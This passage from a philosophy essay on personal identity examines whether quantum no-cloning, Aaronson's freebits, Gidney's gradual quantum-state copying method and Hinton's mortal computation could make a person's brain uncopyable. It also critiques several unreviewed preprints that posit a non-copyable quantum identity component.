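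In *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*, a 2016 interview by Michael Cerullo, Aaronson agrees with Tegmark that decoherence makes it extremely unlikely that the brain is a quantum computer. His own conjecture is compatible with a short decoherence time because it doesn't need the brain to maintain a delicate state for long. The freebit only has to arrive and make a small difference before it is lost.

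But the short times are a serious problem for the view that a quantum state makes Ada the same person throughout her life. If an unknown state disappears almost as soon as her brain interacts with it, the state she has at breakfast is gone by lunchtime. Freebits can't provide a lasting identity either, since each one loses its original state when it has its effect. At best, they provide a series of different states, each of which contributes something unpredictable to her life.

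It's also unclear how much ordinary thought depends on the brain's exact quantum state. A magnetic resonance scanner tips the spins of hydrogen nuclei throughout a patient's head, and the patient comes out with the same memories and opinions. This shows that people survive large changes to at least some of the brain's quantum states. Other states might matter more, but someone who thinks so has to say which ones and how they affect the patient.

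### Waiting for the brain to reveal its state

Suppose that a brain does contain lasting quantum information that matters to who someone is. The software engineer Craig Gidney argues that it might still be possible to copy it. His method in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* (2016) relies on the fact that information which affects someone's behaviour has to interact with the world at some point:

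1. The laboratory moves the important qubits from Ada's brain into a quantum computer, without learning what state they are in.
2. A classical computer keeps a description of everything the laboratory knows about that state. At first it knows nothing.
3. The quantum computer runs the simulated brain. Whenever it performs an operation on the qubits, the classical computer performs the same operation on the description. Whenever it measures a qubit, the classical computer rules out the possibilities that conflict with the result.
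4. After enough measurements, the description becomes nearly exact. The state is now a known one, and the laboratory can prepare as many copies as it wants.

This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem, because the measurements change Ada's original state, and the laboratory copies only the state that results.

Gidney (2016), in *Eve's Quantum Clone Computer*, works through a small example in which Alice keeps a secret qubit on Eve's computer. Alice measures the secret only indirectly, by letting it influence a second qubit, disguising that qubit with a rotation and asking Eve to measure it. She then clears the second qubit and starts again.

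Let $s$ be the probability that the disguise leaves the second qubit's value unchanged. By the usual rules for updating on evidence, the odds that the secret qubit is "on" rather than "off" change after each measurement by a factor of

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\ \text{after an "on" result, or}\quad \frac{1-s}{s}\ \text{after an "off" result.}$$

For the 75-degree rotation that Gidney uses, $s$ is about 0.63, so each result multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.7. If the odds start even, they pass 1,600 to 1 once one result is 14 ahead of the other, which takes about 54 measurements on average. Each measurement also alters the secret qubit, and a qubit that is already mostly "on" is more likely to produce further "on" results, so the odds don't keep returning to even. Eventually the qubit is practically certain to be in one state, and Eve knows which. Gidney also simulated four qubits, some of which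 affect the measurements only indirectly, and Eve ended up with a pretty good copy.

The method fails if the disguise leaves the value unchanged exactly half the time, because the factor is then 1 and Eve never learns anything. Gidney says that a detail that never affects any measurement can hardly matter to who somebody is, although such a detail makes it hard for Eve to know when she has finished. A bigger problem is that the description of $n$ qubits contains $4^n$ numbers, which is already about $10^{24}$ for 40 qubits. Eve might be able to break the problem into smaller pieces, but if she can't, the method is hopeless in practice for a brain with many important qubits.

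The method also fails if the brain keeps becoming entangled with the outside world. Gidney imagines that whenever two people meet, their brains exchange a few thousand entangled pairs, which they can use to recognise each other next time. In that case, the laboratory could never finish describing one brain without including the brains it is entangled with.

Aaronson's freebits might also protect a brain from being copied, since they too are unknown states that come from outside. But the laboratory could keep them out by giving the simulated brain only inputs in known states. A defender of freebits would then have to say that Ada gradually becomes copyable when we shield her from ancient photons. That makes it odd to think her identity depends on being uncopyable, since she doesn't seem to lose her identity by spending a month in a well-shielded room.

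### Eleven identical brains

A series of preprints makes a much stronger claim than Aaronson does. *A Fundamental Physical Theory of Conscious Identity* (2025) proposes that a "Consciousness Identity Factor" attaches itself to the magnetic field of a particular brain. *Eleven Identical Brains Reveal a Non-Copyable Component of Conscious Identity* (2026) argues for something similar by imagining eleven physically identical brains that exist at the same time. If consciousness depends only on the brain's structure or on how it processes information, there are supposed to be three possibilities for the original consciousness:

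- It is in all eleven brains, which contradicts the unity of experience.
- It is in none of them, in which case perfect simulations could replace any of us.
- It is in exactly one, although no physical principle determines which.

The preprint says that none of three leading theories of consciousness can avoid this trilemma, and concludes that each of us must have a quantum component that nobody can copy. It also claims that when someone dies, quantum teleportation transfers this component to a developing nervous system.

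The trilemma is Parfit's problem of division with eleven people instead of two, and the larger number adds nothing to the argument. Zuboff's and Parfit's replies to the original problem also apply here, so the preprint must refute both to show that a new physical component is needed.

The component also changes the example, because if only one brain has it, the eleven brains aren't physically identical. If the other ten are conscious without the component, it isn't needed for experience, and each of those ten people presumably has an identity without it. If each has a different component, the brain's structure was enough for it to acquire one, and we still need to know why the original's component went to that particular brain.

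*A Non-Copyable Component of Conscious Identity* (2026), which appeared a week later, divides the component into an uncopyable carrier of identity, Ψ-I, and a changeable mental pattern, Ψ-G. It now uses teleportation only as a mathematical analogy. The preprint makes six predictions, including that the electrical spikes of "conscious neurons" will differ by 0.5 to 3 millivolts from those in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for how neurons fire. Other predictions treat the carriers as finite in number and conserved, which would constrain population growth.

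Researchers can measure a difference of this size, since a whole spike is roughly 100 millivolts high. But the difference could have an ordinary cause, because Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted their equations to the giant nerve fibre of a squid, and neurons in the human cortex have other channels that change the shape of their spikes. Even a difference that no known mechanism could explain would only be evidence of an unknown influence, and wouldn't show that the influence is quantum mechanical, that nobody can copy it, or that it makes anyone the person they are.

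*Toward a Falsifiable Physical Basis for Numerical Conscious Identity* (2026) is more careful. It says that identity depends only "in part" on Ψ-I, compares its five predictions with validated conventional models, and states that no direct evidence supports the hypothesis. The publisher that hosts the four preprints had not peer-reviewed any of them. Tegmark's calculation raises their main physical difficulty. A carrier that stays with someone for life would have to preserve its quantum state for decades in a warm brain, while interacting with neurons strongly enough to alter their spikes.

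### From "nobody can clone it" to "it makes me who I am"

Even if Ada's brain contains a lasting quantum state that nobody can copy, it doesn't follow that the state makes her who she is. Every warm object, including a cup of tea, has a microscopic state that nobody can copy, and we don't conclude that every warm object has a self. At most, the theorem guarantees that Ada's brain differs physically from any replacement a laboratory could make. This makes her brain unique only in the thin sense, because the theorem isn't about experience.

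Whether anyone can clone a state also depends partly on what people know. Suppose a physicist prepared every important qubit in Ada's brain and wrote down the settings on paper. Anyone with the paper could prepare the same state again. If the paper burned, nobody could, but nothing in Ada's brain would have changed. Someone who thinks Ada is a particular person *because* nobody can copy her state would have to say that burning the paper made her a particular person. This resembles Pruss's envelope case, in which an unread note was supposed to determine who survived.

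This example doesn't apply to Aaronson's freebits, because no record of their state exists anywhere. But Ada would have the same thoughts and the same headache in another universe where somebody did record the photons that reach her brain, without affecting them afterwards. It's difficult to believe that she would have less of an identity there.

It seems Ada could not find out by introspection whether she is copyable, since a conscious emulation, which anyone can copy, would feel just as sure of the answer as she did. Daniel Freeman makes a related point in a comment on Aaronson's talk. He imagines two simulated people having a conversation inside a perfectly reversible quantum computer, and he can't see how the conversation would feel different to them from an ordinary one.

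A person could get some outside evidence about whether they can be copied. Aaronson says that if he talked off the cuff for an hour and someone then opened a sealed envelope containing an exact transcript, he would start to doubt in what sense he existed "as a locus of thought". A successful prediction would strongly suggest that somebody had a very good model of him. We would learn much less from a failed one, because the model might be poor. The transcript would be evidence about copying, not about experience, since a woman who complains of a headache still has the headache even if someone predicted her exact words.

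A defender of the quantum view could instead claim that the state matters because of its effects. If it continually shaped Ada's thoughts in a way that random noise could not, a copy without it would think differently. This is a much better reason to care about the state, but it is the same reason her memories and character matter. Approximate copies preserve most of the state's effects, so they should preserve most of what matters, and the argument could no longer rely on the theorem ruling out exact copies.

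### Computations that die with their hardware

Tying a mind to its hardware does not require quantum physics. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced mortal computation in 2022, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. A conventional computer keeps software separate from hardware, so a program can outlive the machine that runs it. But making every chip behave identically is expensive and uses a lot of energy. Hinton suggests building cheap analog hardware whose parts vary in unknown ways, and letting each device learn to work with its own peculiarities.

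Suppose a connection should pass on a signal at full strength, but the component in the first device multiplies everything by 1.25. The device learns to compensate with a setting of 0.8, because $0.8\times1.25=1$. If we copy that setting to a second device, whose component multiplies by 0.9, the signal comes out at 0.72 of full strength. With billions of such connections, the copied settings would be useless. When the first device breaks, what it learned is lost unless a second device has learned to imitate its outputs, which transfers the skill only approximately.

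The effect of a synapse's strength in Ada's brain plausibly depends on the neurons on either side of it, which differ from anyone else's. A scan that recorded the wiring and the synapse strengths but missed how individual cells differ might produce an emulation that didn't think like Ada, or didn't think at all.

The philosopher and mathematician Johannes Kleiner draws a more radical conclusion in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). He argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, not the ordinary kind that a program specifies and any general-purpose computer can run. If he is right, computationalists should deny that Ada's program produces a headache, whether it runs only in Leeds or in Oslo as well.

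A computation can be mortal in this sense and still be possible to copy. The multipliers in the example are ordinary physical quantities, so an engineer who measured them could work out that the second device needs a setting of about 1.11, or could build a third device with the same quirks as the first. Doing this for a brain might take measurements that no one will ever be able to make, but no theorem rules it out. If someone built a second device that matched the first in every relevant respect, both would carry out the same mortal computation. We would still have to ask whether there were two headaches or one, and whether either of them was Ada's.
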